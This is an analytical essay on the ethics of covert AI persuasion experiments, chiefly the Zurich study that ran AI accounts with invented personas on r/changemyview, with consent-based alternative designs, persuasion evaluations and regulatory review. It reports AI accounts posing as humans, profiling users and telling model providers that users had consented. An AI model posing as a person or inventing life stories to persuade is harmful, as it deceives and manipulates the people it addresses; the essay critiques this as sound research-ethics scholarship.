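Effects can be much smaller in large public programmes than in academic studies. *Using communication to boost vaccination* (Kappes, Toma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight large messaging programmes to encourage routine vaccinations. Two of the evaluations found statistically significant increases, of only 0.59 and 0.16 percentage points, and the review advises agencies to expect smaller effects than academic studies report. The UCLA Anderson Review, discussing other field trials of vaccination messages,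 recommends testing a message in the real world before spending money to use it widely.

Researchers studying political persuasion sometimes have to ask for guesses. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) surveyed 12 academics and campaign practitioners about a video that had moved opinion by 16 percentage points in an experiment, asking how much of that effect would remain a day after people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube ad.

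Differences in attention, exposure to opposing messages and the delay before opinions are measured could account for most of these gaps. Someone who receives a real campaign message may glance at it, hear the opposite view later and forget both, while a survey participant reads the message carefully and answers at once. A study with consent can reproduce all three real-world conditions, so the gaps don't measure the effect of secrecy.

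Researchers could also measure the effect of awareness without running a covert experiment. They would recruit volunteers who agree to receive persuasive messages at unknown times over several months, then randomly choose half of them to get regular reminders about the study. If a message moves the reminded group by 5 points and the others by 8, awareness reduces persuasion, and the effect on people unaware of the study is probably at least 8. If both groups move by 8, awareness probably matters little. All the volunteers would still know they were in a study, so the test couldn't measure the effect on people who are completely unaware, but it would show whether awareness makes estimates too high or too low.

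### Designs that avoid a covert experiment

OpenAI has tested how persuasive its models are using old discussions from r/changemyview. According to the *o3-mini system card*, OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either kind of reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated how likely a randomly chosen AI reply was to score higher than a randomly chosen human one. The probability was roughly 80% to 90% for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini.

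OpenAI describes this as the models' percentile among humans, but it isn't comparable with the Zurich team's percentiles, which ranked commenters by how often they earned deltas. The evaluators weren't the people who held the opinions, so the test measures how persuasive a reply looks to an outsider. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of a political message's quality did not necessarily match its effect on attitudes.

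Archived discussions from before 2016, such as those in *I understand your perspective*, are free of AI-written replies, but they are the most likely to be in a model's training data, so the model may have learned which replies persuaded people. Newer discussions reduce that risk but may contain AI-written comments. The main advantage of using archives is that no one's conversation changes, although the people who wrote the posts never agreed to their use.

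A purpose-built forum would restore live discussion. Researchers could recruit and pay a few hundred people, tell them that some accounts may be AI, and let them argue for a month. Every reader would have consented, and the researchers could control which opposing arguments people saw. But members would have joined because they were invited. They would have no reputation to protect and no old acquaintances there, and many would leave when the payments stopped. Such a forum could show how AI accounts affect a discussion, but not an established community.

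Volunteers who agree to unannounced messages can stay in their usual surroundings. They can also mark any message they suspect of coming from the study, which measures how well they detect AI. If they marked 30% of the AI messages and 25% of ordinary ones, they would barely be able to tell the two apart, even though they knew AI messages were coming. That would be stronger evidence that AI messages pass as ordinary ones than the absence of complaints on r/changemyview, where nobody had asked users to look. The design can't show how people behave without any warning, and it may make volunteers suspicious of their friends. Limiting the study to one app or forum would reduce that harm.

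Simulated users remove the human subjects. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and another plays a person who has just received $100. An o3-mini model without its safety measures got a payment in 79% of conversations, but only 9% of the available money. In a second game, MakeMeSay, it succeeded in 73% of attempts at getting another model to say a secret codeword before that model guessed the word. Both games used GPT-4o as the target, so they show how well one model can manipulate another.

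Researchers are still studying whether models respond as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) investigates how they differ, partly by giving models a forum post and a reply and asking them to predict whether the poster would award a delta. Until such predictions prove reliable, simulations are most useful for screening. A researcher can run a thousand simulated conversations to check whether a model starts inventing abuse stories, and correct its instructions before it talks to real people.

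### The Reddit study redesigned with consent

Suppose a team wants to measure how much an AI reply changes opinions on r/changemyview, and the moderators are willing to consider the idea. The team first sets up a six-month research pool like the one described earlier and tells its members that some replies may come from an AI or a hired writer. A notice at the top of the forum tells everyone else that the study is running, and the moderators suspend the ban on undisclosed AI for these replies only.

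When a member starts a discussion, the system discards it if it concerns abuse, suicide or similar subjects. Otherwise the member rates their opinion from 0 to 100, and the system randomly assigns the post to one of three conditions:

- **No added reply.** The discussion proceeds as usual.
- **AI reply.** A model writes one reply, without profiling the member or inventing a life story.
- **Human reply.** A hired writer spends 20 minutes on a reply under the same rules.

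The member rates the opinion again after a day and after a month. After the last rating, the team tells the member which reply, if any, was part of the study, and labels that reply for later readers. Each member takes part with only one post.

The first condition measures how much people change their minds anyway, which the Reddit study could not do. Comparing the other two shows whether AI is more persuasive than a person who is making an effort.

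The sample depends on how small an effect the team wants to detect. One more reply among dozens will probably do less than a private conversation, so a difference of 4 points is a sensible target. Assume that individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the car-ban example. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points at the usual 5% threshold, each condition needs

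2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 4² ≈ 392 posts

or 1,176 in all. If 30% of members don't return for the later ratings, the team has to start with 1,680 posts, or 560 per condition. The hired writers would need about 187 hours.

That is more than the Zurich team's 1,061 posts, but the forum could supply enough. At the earlier rough estimate of 115 discussions a day, it produces about 20,700 in six months, and the team would need about one in twelve. If only 3% of discussions came from members, the team would have about 145 complete cases per condition, enough to reliably detect a difference of 6.6 points. It could still use deltas as a second measure. It would start with 560 posts per condition and need about 315 to distinguish the generic AI comments' worst-case success rate of 7.6% from the published human rate of 2.7%.

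The redesign still loses several things:

- **People who refuse.** The team could compare members' past deltas with other users' to see whether members change their minds unusually often. It could adjust for that difference, but not for differences that leave no public trace.
- **Complete ignorance.** The notice and the ratings would remind members of the study. Random reminders could measure part of this effect, but detecting a 4-point difference between reminded and unreminded members would take about four times as many posts.
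- **The effect of lies.** The study would show what AI can do with honest arguments, so it could understate the threat from propagandists who invent victims and experts.
- **Undetected AI accounts.** Members would know that AI might be present, so the study could not show whether a community with no warning would notice it.

The moderators might also refuse even an honest version of the study with a public notice. The team would then have to find another forum or build its own, and would learn less about r/changemyview.

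## The argument for covert experiments, premise by premise

Defenders of covert experiments think the gaps left by studies with consent are serious enough to justify not asking. Nobody seems to have published a complete defence of the Reddit study, but the researchers' statements and a few sympathetic commentators supply most of one. In its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. Malicious actors can already use AI to persuade people covertly.
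2. Societies need to know how well this works in order to defend themselves.
3. Only covert experiments in real settings can show this.
4. A careful experiment adds little harm.
5. When the benefit is large and the harm is small, researchers may go ahead without consent.

If all five are true, some covert experiments are permissible. The Reddit study would still have to be one of them.

### What societies need to know

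The threat from malicious actors is the easiest premise to accept. Jaidka and Ahmed cite threat reports about people who used language models to write comments and invent personas for covert campaigns. Tom Bartlett, who wrote about the Reddit study for The Atlantic, told NPR (2025) that nobody would know about the study's accounts if the researchers hadn't revealed them.

Some of the campaigns in those reports had little success. The premise requires only that such campaigns are possible, so these failures don't refute it, but they do affect what defenders need to learn. A campaign can fail because its comments don't persuade anyone or because hardly anyone reads them. The Reddit study measured persuasion among people who had asked for arguments, so it couldn't show how a campaign would reach readers.

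Research helps with defence only if the results could change what somebody does. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich team called on platforms to develop better detection, content verification and transparency. The team would presumably have made the same recommendations if personalised comments had succeeded 9% of the time instead of 18%. Laboratory work had already given platforms reason to worry. The Atlantic describes an experiment led by Giovanni Spitale, in which AI produced more persuasive disinformation than people did and participants couldn't reliably tell AI posts from real ones. Spitale opposes experimenting on Reddit users without their knowledge, because that community depends on mutual trust.

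Other decisions depend on more detailed results. A platform deciding whether to verify claims of personal experience needs to know how much more persuasive an argument becomes when its writer invents such experience. A legislator who wants to restrict political profiling needs to know whether profiling makes messages more persuasive. The Reddit study could not answer either question.

Publishing detailed results would also help propagandists, but they can run their own experiments without an ethics committee's approval and count the deltas their comments earn. If only honest researchers refrain from such experiments, propagandists may end up knowing more about what works than the people trying to stop them. This is a good reason to do the research, though not necessarily to do it covertly.

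### Whether secrecy is necessary and the harm small

The researchers' claim that "an unaware setting was necessary" is true only for studying people who would refuse to take part or who have had no warning, as the previous section showed. iAfrica quoted Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, as saying of the study, "It didn't have to be done this way."

Narrowing the claim weakens the whole argument, because the benefit that has to justify secrecy is then only what a study with consent would miss, not everything societies could learn about AI persuasion. If an AI shifts volunteers' views by 8 points and unwarned people's by 9, the covert study improves the estimate by one point. Defenders can reply that nobody knows how large the difference is, and that it might be much larger.

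Researchers may also be able to study unwarned people without deceiving anyone themselves. When a platform catches a real covert campaign, it has the campaign's comments and users' replies. Researchers could compare those replies with replies to similar comments by people. The comparison wouldn't be randomised, so it would be less reliable than an experiment.

The premise about harm concerns only the harm an experiment adds. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested that the team could have justified its study by showing that the forum was already full of automated manipulation at least as bad as its own. Another said, without offering evidence, that bots make up 95% of Reddit. If the forum had a similar share of bots, a thousand more AI comments would hardly have changed it.

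This defence has two problems. First, even if the experiment added little to the deception already on the forum, the people it deceived can still object, just as a pickpocket's victim can complain however many other pickpockets are around. Second, if bots had overrun the forum, they would have written many of the comments in the study's human baseline and might also have awarded some of the deltas, as Alpert and Adams suspected. A greater number of bots would therefore reduce both the harm the experiment added and the value of its results.

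Still, critics can't reasonably demand that research cause no harm, because even ordinary surveys cause some. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which a survey with 18 questions about conspiracy theories increased belief in such theories by 3%. The increase mostly disappeared when the questions also offered an alternative explanation. Careful design can keep harm small in covert studies too.

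### When consent may give way

People disagree most fundamentally about the last premise. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in a statement reposted by the AI Incident Database, said that good intentions towards the public do not excuse researchers from their responsibilities to participants. Matt Hodgkinson, a member of the Committee on Publication Ethics speaking for himself, accepted that deception is sometimes justified in research but said that "this feels excessive". A more sympathetic reader of Retraction Watch argued that AI manipulation might already be tearing society apart and that the need to understand it could be great enough to override consent.

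Researchers in other fields sometimes study people without their consent. Security researchers set up honeypots, decoy computers that look vulnerable, and record what attackers do to them. Asking the attackers for consent would reveal the decoy. Sen and colleagues consider this justifiable when the risks are minimal, the study doesn't significantly violate anyone's rights, and the public interest is substantial. Economists send employers fictitious job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, to find out whether employers discriminate by race. Each employer loses a few minutes, and few would discriminate openly if they knew about the test.

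These examples show that the requirement for consent can be overridden, but their subjects are doing something that affects other people. The attacker is trying to break into a computer, and the employer is deciding who gets a job. Someone who posts an opinion on teachers' pay and asks strangers to test it is doing nothing to anyone. The job applications also aren't meant to change what employers think about the world, whereas a persuasion experiment succeeds only by changing its subjects' minds.

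A large benefit and a small harm aren't enough to justify a covert experiment. Suppose researchers secretly put a safe, mild drug in commuters' coffee to see whether it prevents colds. The benefit could be enormous and the harm trivial, but most people would be outraged. A defender of covert persuasion experiments can answer that putting a drug in someone's body is more intrusive than adding a comment to their conversation. That is a fair distinction, but a defender who draws it accepts that the kind of intrusion matters as well as the amount of harm.

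The argument therefore depends mainly on the claims that secrecy is necessary and that the need for consent can be outweighed. A critic could accept the other premises and still reject covert experiments.

### Companies that never ask

Defenders can also point out that businesses run covert experiments every day. According to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research* (2025), large technology companies such as Amazon and Google run tens of thousands of experiments a year, and most people don't notice them. In a typical A/B test, software randomly shows each user one of two versions of a page, then compares what the two groups do.

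Fast Company's *Why I'm Thankful for an Unethical Study* (2025) asks why technology companies may manipulate people if researchers may not. One could respond by giving researchers more freedom or by setting stricter rules for companies, and the article favours stricter rules. It calls the Reddit study unethical but worthwhile, because the scandal drew attention to what bots are already doing to the internet. However, the public learned this from the disclosure of the experiment rather than from its success rates.

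Most company tests are also much milder than the Reddit study. A shop that tries two layouts for its checkout page isn't hiding who it is or what it wants. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (2022) describes the risk of such tests as usually minimal. For strategies that people might consider deceptive or manipulative, it suggests using a website that the researchers control, where they can ask for consent or debrief people afterwards.

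Academics are also allowed to run the milder kind of test. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* (2024) reports an experiment with Covid-19 vaccination advertisements in six countries. Meta, Facebook's owner, randomly showed users different versions, and the researchers compared how often people clicked through to a vaccination sign-up site. The researchers saw only totals and didn't ask for consent, and the review board at the University of Texas at Austin approved the study on that basis. People who saw an advertisement didn't know about the experiment, but they could see that it was an advertisement.

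The public doesn't excuse companies that go further, either. Facebook's experiment on emotions caused an outcry, as did the dating site OkCupid's experiment that misled users about how well they matched a potential date. Casey Fiesler told The Atlantic that Reddit users were angrier than Facebook's had been because the Reddit study "felt a lot more personal". People seem to judge companies and researchers by roughly the same standard, even though companies face fewer rules. That difference in rules is a better reason to review companies' deceptive experiments than to stop reviewing universities'.

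### Whether people just dislike experiments

Some of the anger might have little to do with AI or lies, because people may dislike experiments even when the treatments are harmless. Meyer, Heck and colleagues tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of precautions that prevent infections. One group read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, and another that the director put up posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to see which worked better.

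On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average and the posters 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74. This is strange, because every patient in the experiment gets something that people were happy for the director to give to everyone. Ideas about consent partly explain this. In the four studies where the researchers analysed participants' comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that the patients hadn't consented or received notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy, although the director hadn't asked those patients either.

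Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert is unacceptable to 30%, and so is a peanut dessert, but an experiment that hands out one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even though no one dislikes experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the original scenarios and found that people had rated the experiments about the same as the policy they liked less (3.48 against 3.44). They had to estimate the second figure, because each original participant had rated only one option.

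In later studies, the original team had the same people rate both policies and the experiment. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) found that in four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. About a quarter of the 1,955 participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But while 44% ranked the experiment worst of the three options, 37% ranked it best.

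Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis later reproduced the effect when they repeated an original study exactly, but not when they varied it, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the new versions changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered, and that the effect appeared on some measures. The dislike of experiments is probably real in some situations, but it depends a lot on how researchers describe the experiment.

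Even if everyone disliked experiments, that wouldn't explain away the objections to the Reddit study. The dislike is puzzling only when people would accept either treatment for everyone. If Reddit announced that an AI would answer posts about sexual violence while posing as a survivor, people would object even with no mention of an experiment. The hospital director had the authority to choose badges or posters, whereas the Zurich team had no authority to introduce AI comments on r/changemyview. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that researchers can make an objectionable experiment acceptable by removing the objectionable treatments, which for the Reddit study would mean starting with the personas.

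The research is more relevant to honest experiments than to covert ones. Michelle Meyer argues in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that people who reject experiments leave decisions to the intuitions of whoever runs a company or hospital. A forum would make this mistake if it were willing to introduce labelled AI replies for everyone but refused to try them on half its posts first.

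### A test borrowed from infection trials

Sen and colleagues propose standards for what they call social challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately expose people or communities to risks such as deception or loss of privacy in order to learn something. They adapted the standards from medical infection trials. The Reddit study does poorly on most of them:

| Standard | What it requires | The Reddit study |
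|---|---|---|
| Scientific rationale | An important problem and a sound design | Important problem, weak design |
| No alternative | Evidence that other methods can't provide equivalent knowledge | True only for people without warning |
| Independent review | An outside body that examines the risks and any deception | Advisory review, with reservations |
| Limits on third-party risk | Protection and debriefing for others affected | No known protection for silent readers |
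| Public engagement | Consultation that helps to shape the study | None before it began |

When people don't know they are in a study, researchers have further duties. They should justify the deception to an oversight board, show that no less harmful method exists, and limit the exposure in scope, frequency and emotional weight. They should debrief people and let them withdraw their data where possible, and be open about their methods. If they can't get individual consent, they should get approval from the platform or the moderators. Meeting that last duty would have been enough to stop the Reddit study, because the moderators have said they would have refused.

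The comparison with medicine is weak on consent. Volunteers in infection trials agree to be infected, and no ethics committee would let researchers secretly infect strangers, however mild the virus. Sen and colleagues take their safeguards from trials that depend on consent, then allow social researchers to do without it in some cases. One is where consent is impossible and taking part doesn't affect people's autonomy. But they also say that people who unknowingly deal with a bot have their autonomy compromised, so a covert bot study could hardly qualify on that ground. It would have to rely on the public interest, which brings back the dispute over whether a large benefit can override the need for consent.

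The standard on alternatives is also easier to meet than it looks. Sen and colleagues ask whether another method could match the study's validity, scale and realism. A covert study is nearly always more realistic than one with consent, so researchers could nearly always claim that no alternative is equivalent. A better test would be whether the extra realism is likely to change a decision.

### A covert study that meets every condition

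Suppose a platform's rules and the law both allow unlabelled AI comments, and the platform is deciding whether to require labels. It wants to know whether a label makes people harder to persuade. Volunteers who knew about the study would look out for labels, so a study with consent might overstate the labels' effect.

The researchers choose a forum where people debate household questions, such as whether a heat pump is worth the money. The moderators agree, and so does an ethics committee with the power to refuse. The researchers describe the plan to users of similar forums, and only 4% say they would object to being included. A model writes one reply to each selected post, without inventing a life story or using a profile of the reader, and a researcher checks the facts. Half of the replies, chosen at random, carry a label.

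If a label cut the success rate from 17% to 9%, the team would need about 550 posts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After two weeks, it would message every poster to explain what happened, offer to delete their data, and label the remaining replies for later readers.

This study meets all the conditions. The threat is real, the answer would settle a policy, a study of volunteers can't fully provide it, and a factual reply about heat pumps is very unlikely to hurt anyone. But if the survey is right, about 22 of the 550 posters would have said no if asked. They can withdraw their data, but they have already spent part of an evening on somebody else's research. Anyone who thinks consent exists to give people control will say the team wronged them, however well it designed the study.

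The wrong is small, however, and the platform has to impose something on those 22 people. If it skips the study and either requires labels everywhere or decides against them, it makes the same choice for them based on a guess. The research on people's dislike of experiments does apply here, because users of this forum already accept AI comments with or without a label.

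## Who authorises such research and who answers for it

The heat-pump study relies on an ethics committee with the power to refuse, which the Zurich committee lacked. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) states that the law requires a review only for projects covered by the Swiss act on human research. For other projects, each faculty offers its own review, which researchers may want as a safeguard or because a funder or publisher demands it. The policy lists experiments on unaware people and deliberate deception among the designs that can harm participants, but it does not require the faculty review even for these.

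### Advice that does not bind

Under the University of Zurich's rules of procedure, the committee can give a positive opinion, with or without conditions, or a negative one. The rules give it no power to monitor a study or punish anyone.

The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), the committee's advice to applicants, says that when an opinion is conditional, the registration takes effect only once the researchers have met the conditions. If the same rule applied in April 2024, the committee could have made compliance with Reddit's rules a condition, and the team would have had no valid approval to cite until it complied. The university calls the committee's three points recommendations, so the committee seems to have given advice rather than set conditions. The team later gave the moderators an approval number, 24.04.01.

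The advice is also hard to reconcile with approval. The forum bans undisclosed AI, so a covert study there could not "fully" comply with the platform's rules. The committee should have either rejected the covert version or asked how the team would get permission. However, the committee may not have known which forum the team would use, since the university describes the application as covering "online forums and subreddits" in general.

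The committee also sees little of the science. Under its guidance for applicants, it judges only whether a project meets minimum ethical standards, and it asks them to leave out detailed scientific descriptions. Yet the same guidance allows deception only if the expected benefit outweighs it and no honest method would work, and both are difficult to judge without knowing the design. A committee working this way would probably not notice that the Reddit study had no untouched posts for comparison, or was too small to test personalisation.

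A light review is sometimes justified. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's committee deemed the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) exempt, although the researchers set out to make people believe falsehoods. The participants had consented, knew they were talking to an AI, and received a correction before leaving. Zurich's committee had a harder case because none of those protections was guaranteed.

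### A design that changed after review

According to the CMV Mod Team, the ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. Alpert and Adams repeat this but cite no other evidence. Research Live reports that the university described the application as concerning "value-based political discourse". This partly supports the claim, but the phrase describes the subject of the debates and not necessarily the method of arguing. Nobody has published the application. The claim is probably true, because the moderators had corresponded with both the researchers and the university, and the researchers' reported reply defended the personalisation without denying the change.

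It is less clear whether the switch broke a rule. The researchers told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which cover several related studies whose details are still open. Under the rules of procedure, researchers "should" file an amendment if a change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on the committee's checklist. The researchers themselves decide whether a change has this effect.

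This test works badly for a study that was already covert. A near-identical checklist from 2022, apparently the University of Zurich's, includes the questions of whether people will take part without knowing it and whether the researchers will deceive them. If the team had answered "yes" to both in April 2024, adding personalisation could not have changed those answers. Another question is whether the researchers will request sensitive information from participants. The Zurich team didn't request any, because a model inferred it from old posts. A team could therefore add political profiling to a covert study and honestly conclude that the checklist required no amendment.

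A better rule would require a new review whenever researchers change what they do to participants or what they learn about them. It would create more work for the committee, which meets about every two months, but its chair could approve minor changes in a day.

### A researcher who leaves

The lead researcher left the university in September 2024, before the experiment began. The University of Zurich's guidance for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), states that the ethics committee considers an application if at least one applicant belongs to the faculty. Neither the guidance nor the rules of procedure cover what happens when that person leaves.

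A positive opinion lasts up to 48 months, so one from April 2024 could run until April 2028. If it covers the project even after the researchers leave the university, they could keep citing the university's approval long after it had lost any authority over them. If it depends on their membership of the university, it lapsed before the first AI comment appeared. The university has disclaimed responsibility for the study but has not said which interpretation it accepts.

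The committee does ask students and junior researchers who may leave before the data retention period ends to name someone in their application who will be responsible for destroying the data. For a thesis, the 2018 policy also makes the main supervisor responsible for arranging the review. The university could go further by requiring every covert study to name a current member who answers for it, and ending the approval when nobody is left to do so.

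### What Zurich has changed

Retraction Watch's follow-up, *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to ‘stricter review process’*, reported that a university official had confirmed the formal warning and promised more rigorous review. According to Synopsis, the university also promised "firmer recommendations", but no published change makes the committee's opinions binding.

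The clearest change is in the University of Zurich's spring 2026 checklist, which asks whether a project might conflict with the norms of the participants' community or platform. The 2022 version has no such question. The explanation mentions online platforms with their own rules and says that respecting them often requires working with their representatives. It is unclear whether the Reddit study prompted the new question, since the committee had already raised the platform's rules in April 2024.

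The 2026 checklist is more permissive in two ways. Researchers may depart from local rules if they carefully weigh and justify doing so, whereas the committee had advised the Zurich team to comply fully. The checklist also recommends, rather than requires, that anyone who answers "yes" to one of the main questions apply for approval, which was mandatory under the 2022 version.

The September 2025 guidance is stricter about what happens after data collection. Researchers who deceive people or collect data covertly must explain this to them as soon as collection ends. If the collection was covert, they must also get participants' written consent before using the data. The Zurich team would not have met these requirements, because it told the moderators and left users to find out from them.

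### Who else could have stopped the study

| Who | Main power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Hide or ban accounts, sue | Hid 21 of 34 accounts, later banned the rest and announced legal demands |
| Moderators | Remove comments, warn users | Acted only after the researchers told them |
| AI companies | Refuse requests, close accounts | No known action |
| Funders | Withhold money | No known funder |
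| Journals | Reject or retract a paper | The team withdrew first |

Reddit had the most direct power, and it banned some of the accounts without knowing about the experiment. Alpert and Adams ask why it banned the rest only after the moderators complained. The most likely explanation is that Reddit had not found them. Once it had the list, it could ban them immediately, but it would have needed a court to make the researchers apologise or delete their data.

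A platform's filters also don't distinguish ethical experiments from unethical ones. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) posted AI comments under YouTube videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", a group of online communities focused on masculinity. The comments or the profile disclosed that an AI was posting. YouTube removed many of the first comments, probably because of their links or the disclosure. The researchers then dropped the links and waited hours between comments, and more got through. If the disclosure did cause some of the removals, the filter made it easier for bots to post when they hid that they were bots.

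The companies that made the models had rules against this use. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited using its models to convince people that they were talking to a human, and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 prohibited presenting its output as human-written. OpenAI's terms for individual users had a similar ban, though the team may have had a business account with different terms. These rules are hard to enforce. Anyone can run Llama on their own hardware, where Meta can't see how it is used. Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle have noticed repeated instructions to profile Reddit users, but the instructions said that the users had consented, and neither company could easily check this.

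According to the 2018 policy, funders often insist on ethical review, but this study hardly needed a funder. Sixteen drafts for each of 1,061 posts comes to about 17,000. At 500 tokens per draft (a token is a word or part of one) and $15 per million tokens, a typical price in late 2024, the drafts would have cost about $130. Profiling users and choosing among the drafts would have added to this, but a researcher could still have paid for all of it personally.

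Journals have more influence, because most academics want to publish, but they don't always use it. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Many of these studies presumably involved only reading old posts. But the article describes researchers who retracted a study of social media posts after extensive complaints, some of them from the community they had studied, even though they had ethical approval.

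### When the platform itself needs studying

If researchers always need a platform's permission, the platform can block research that might embarrass it. Reddit has financial reasons to do so. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that advertising beside users' posts brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in one quarter, and that Google reportedly pays $60 million a year to license the posts. Reddit asks for proof that a person is behind an account only when it already suspects a bot. A study showing that many bots escape suspicion could hurt Reddit's business.

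Permission from Reddit is also different from permission from the moderators. Samia Hurst told Horizons that research in a community needs the consent of its authority, a rule originally meant for rural communities. She compared moderators to a school's administration, whose permission researchers seek before they arrive. The moderators of r/changemyview earn nothing from advertising. They said they would have declined the study, which they saw as an intrusion on the forum's users.

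If a school may be mistreating its pupils, inspectors can enter without its agreement, but researchers can't appoint themselves inspectors. The equivalent for platforms is a legal right of access that someone else supervises. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers such a right to data from the largest platforms, for studying risks to society, but it doesn't let them experiment on users.

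Researchers can also study a platform against its wishes without deceiving its users. They could, for example, invite 50 volunteers to a private subreddit, explain everything to them, and run 34 AI accounts there to see how many of them Reddit hides. This might break Reddit's rules, but the company would be the only party not told. In 2020 a US federal court ruled on a similar question in a case about academics who planned to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. It held that breaking the sites' terms would not in itself be a crime under the federal hacking law, though a company could still close the accounts or sue.

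A company's refusal shouldn't decide whether research goes ahead if the refusal protects only the company. That principle would not have justified the Zurich team's experiment, which was on users. The team measured how well AI persuades people, and learned about Reddit's defences only because 21 of the team's accounts disappeared.

### Companies that test persuasion on their own users

The persuasion studies that receive the most ethical review are often the least objectionable. The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used only people who had consented, and both an Oxford ethics committee and the research assurance board of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, approved them. A company might need no outside review to run a similar comparison on its own chatbot's users. As the Facebook case showed, American rules on consent generally don't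 cover privately funded company research.

The persuasion tests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published used archived posts, simulations or recruited participants. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI had an agreement with Reddit to use its content for training, an advantage most academics lack. The people who wrote the posts had no say in that agreement, just as they had none in the Zurich experiment, but OpenAI did not try to change their minds.

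A company testing ordinary users might instead give half of them a version of its chatbot trained to be more persuasive and ask all of them about a tax policy a week later, without telling anyone about the test. The users would know they were talking to an AI but not that they were in an experiment.

The EU's AI Act would do little to prevent companies from running such experiments secretly. Since 2 August 2026 it has required them to disclose the use of AI, but not the experiment, so a company could label its chatbot and still secretly compare two versions of it. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A slightly more persuasive argument about taxes would rarely meet that threshold.

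The EU AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption doesn't cover a commercial chatbot merely because its maker is also running an experiment. Another exemption covers research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act provides for informed consent when companies test certain high-risk systems on people in the real world before release. These include systems intended to influence how people vote, but not general chatbots that happen to discuss politics.

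The research exemption could have helped the Zurich team more than it helps companies. The team built its system purely for an experiment, so a similar team in the EU today could argue that the duty to disclose AI doesn't apply. The general-purpose models inside the system would still fall under the Act. According to a recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, research should also follow recognised ethical standards. The law leaves the decision about secrecy largely to ethics committees, some of which can only advise.

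American rules are patchier. California has banned undisclosed bots since 2019, but only those meant to sell something or influence a vote. An AI that posed as a teacher to argue about teachers' pay would usually be legal.

A simple reform would require companies and universities alike to get outside approval for any experiment designed to change people's opinions without their knowledge. The rule wouldn't cover product changes such as moving a button, which aren't meant to change anyone's opinion, so companies could still make these daily changes without the committee delays they would object to.

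### Whether to publish

The university argued against suppressing the study, saying that its important insights outweighed minimal risks such as trauma. But trauma was the wrong risk to weigh in deciding whether to publish. Any trauma came from the experiment, which was over. Refusing to publish could not undo that trauma, and a paper that identified no users would have added little to it.

The moderators argued that publication would "dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers", and that losing the paper was a reasonable penalty for breaking the forum's rules. The part of the university's reply that they quoted doesn't address the fear of further intrusion, which is plausible because academics build careers on publications and the Zurich team's headline result would have attracted many citations.

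It is unclear how well the penalty works. The award experiment on Reddit began in the same month as the scandal, and its team continued it for another nine months without asking users for consent, despite what had happened to the Zurich paper. The award experiment's deceptions were much milder, so the team may have thought it unfair to compare the two.

Withholding the paper also left a striking claim in circulation and made it harder to correct. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the abstract, and Horizons told its readers that the AI had been three to six times more successful than humans. The public lost the full data, including whether the 583 missing posts had earned any deltas. A peer reviewer could have demanded those figures.

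### Using results obtained without consent

Medicine has argued for decades about whether to publish the results of unethical research. Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist who exposed unethical experiments on patients in 1966, compared their results to illegally obtained evidence, which American courts exclude even when it is important. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, says that journals should not accept reports of research that violates its principles.

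The main argument for excluding unethically obtained results is deterrence, as it is in court, where police who can't use illegally obtained evidence have less reason to gather it. The court rule lets some guilty people go free, and a rule against unethical results would sometimes deprive society of useful knowledge. Excluding the Reddit study would lose little, since its most original question, about personalisation, got no usable answer. Much more would be lost if a covert study had found a reliable way to protect people from a manipulation campaign that was still running.

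Others object that using the results wrongs the subjects a second time, because the researchers took their reactions without permission and every later use takes advantage of that. But some subjects might prefer that something good came of the research. Researchers can find out by following the University of Zurich's guidance on consent after covert collection, which is to ask the subjects and use only the data of those who agree.

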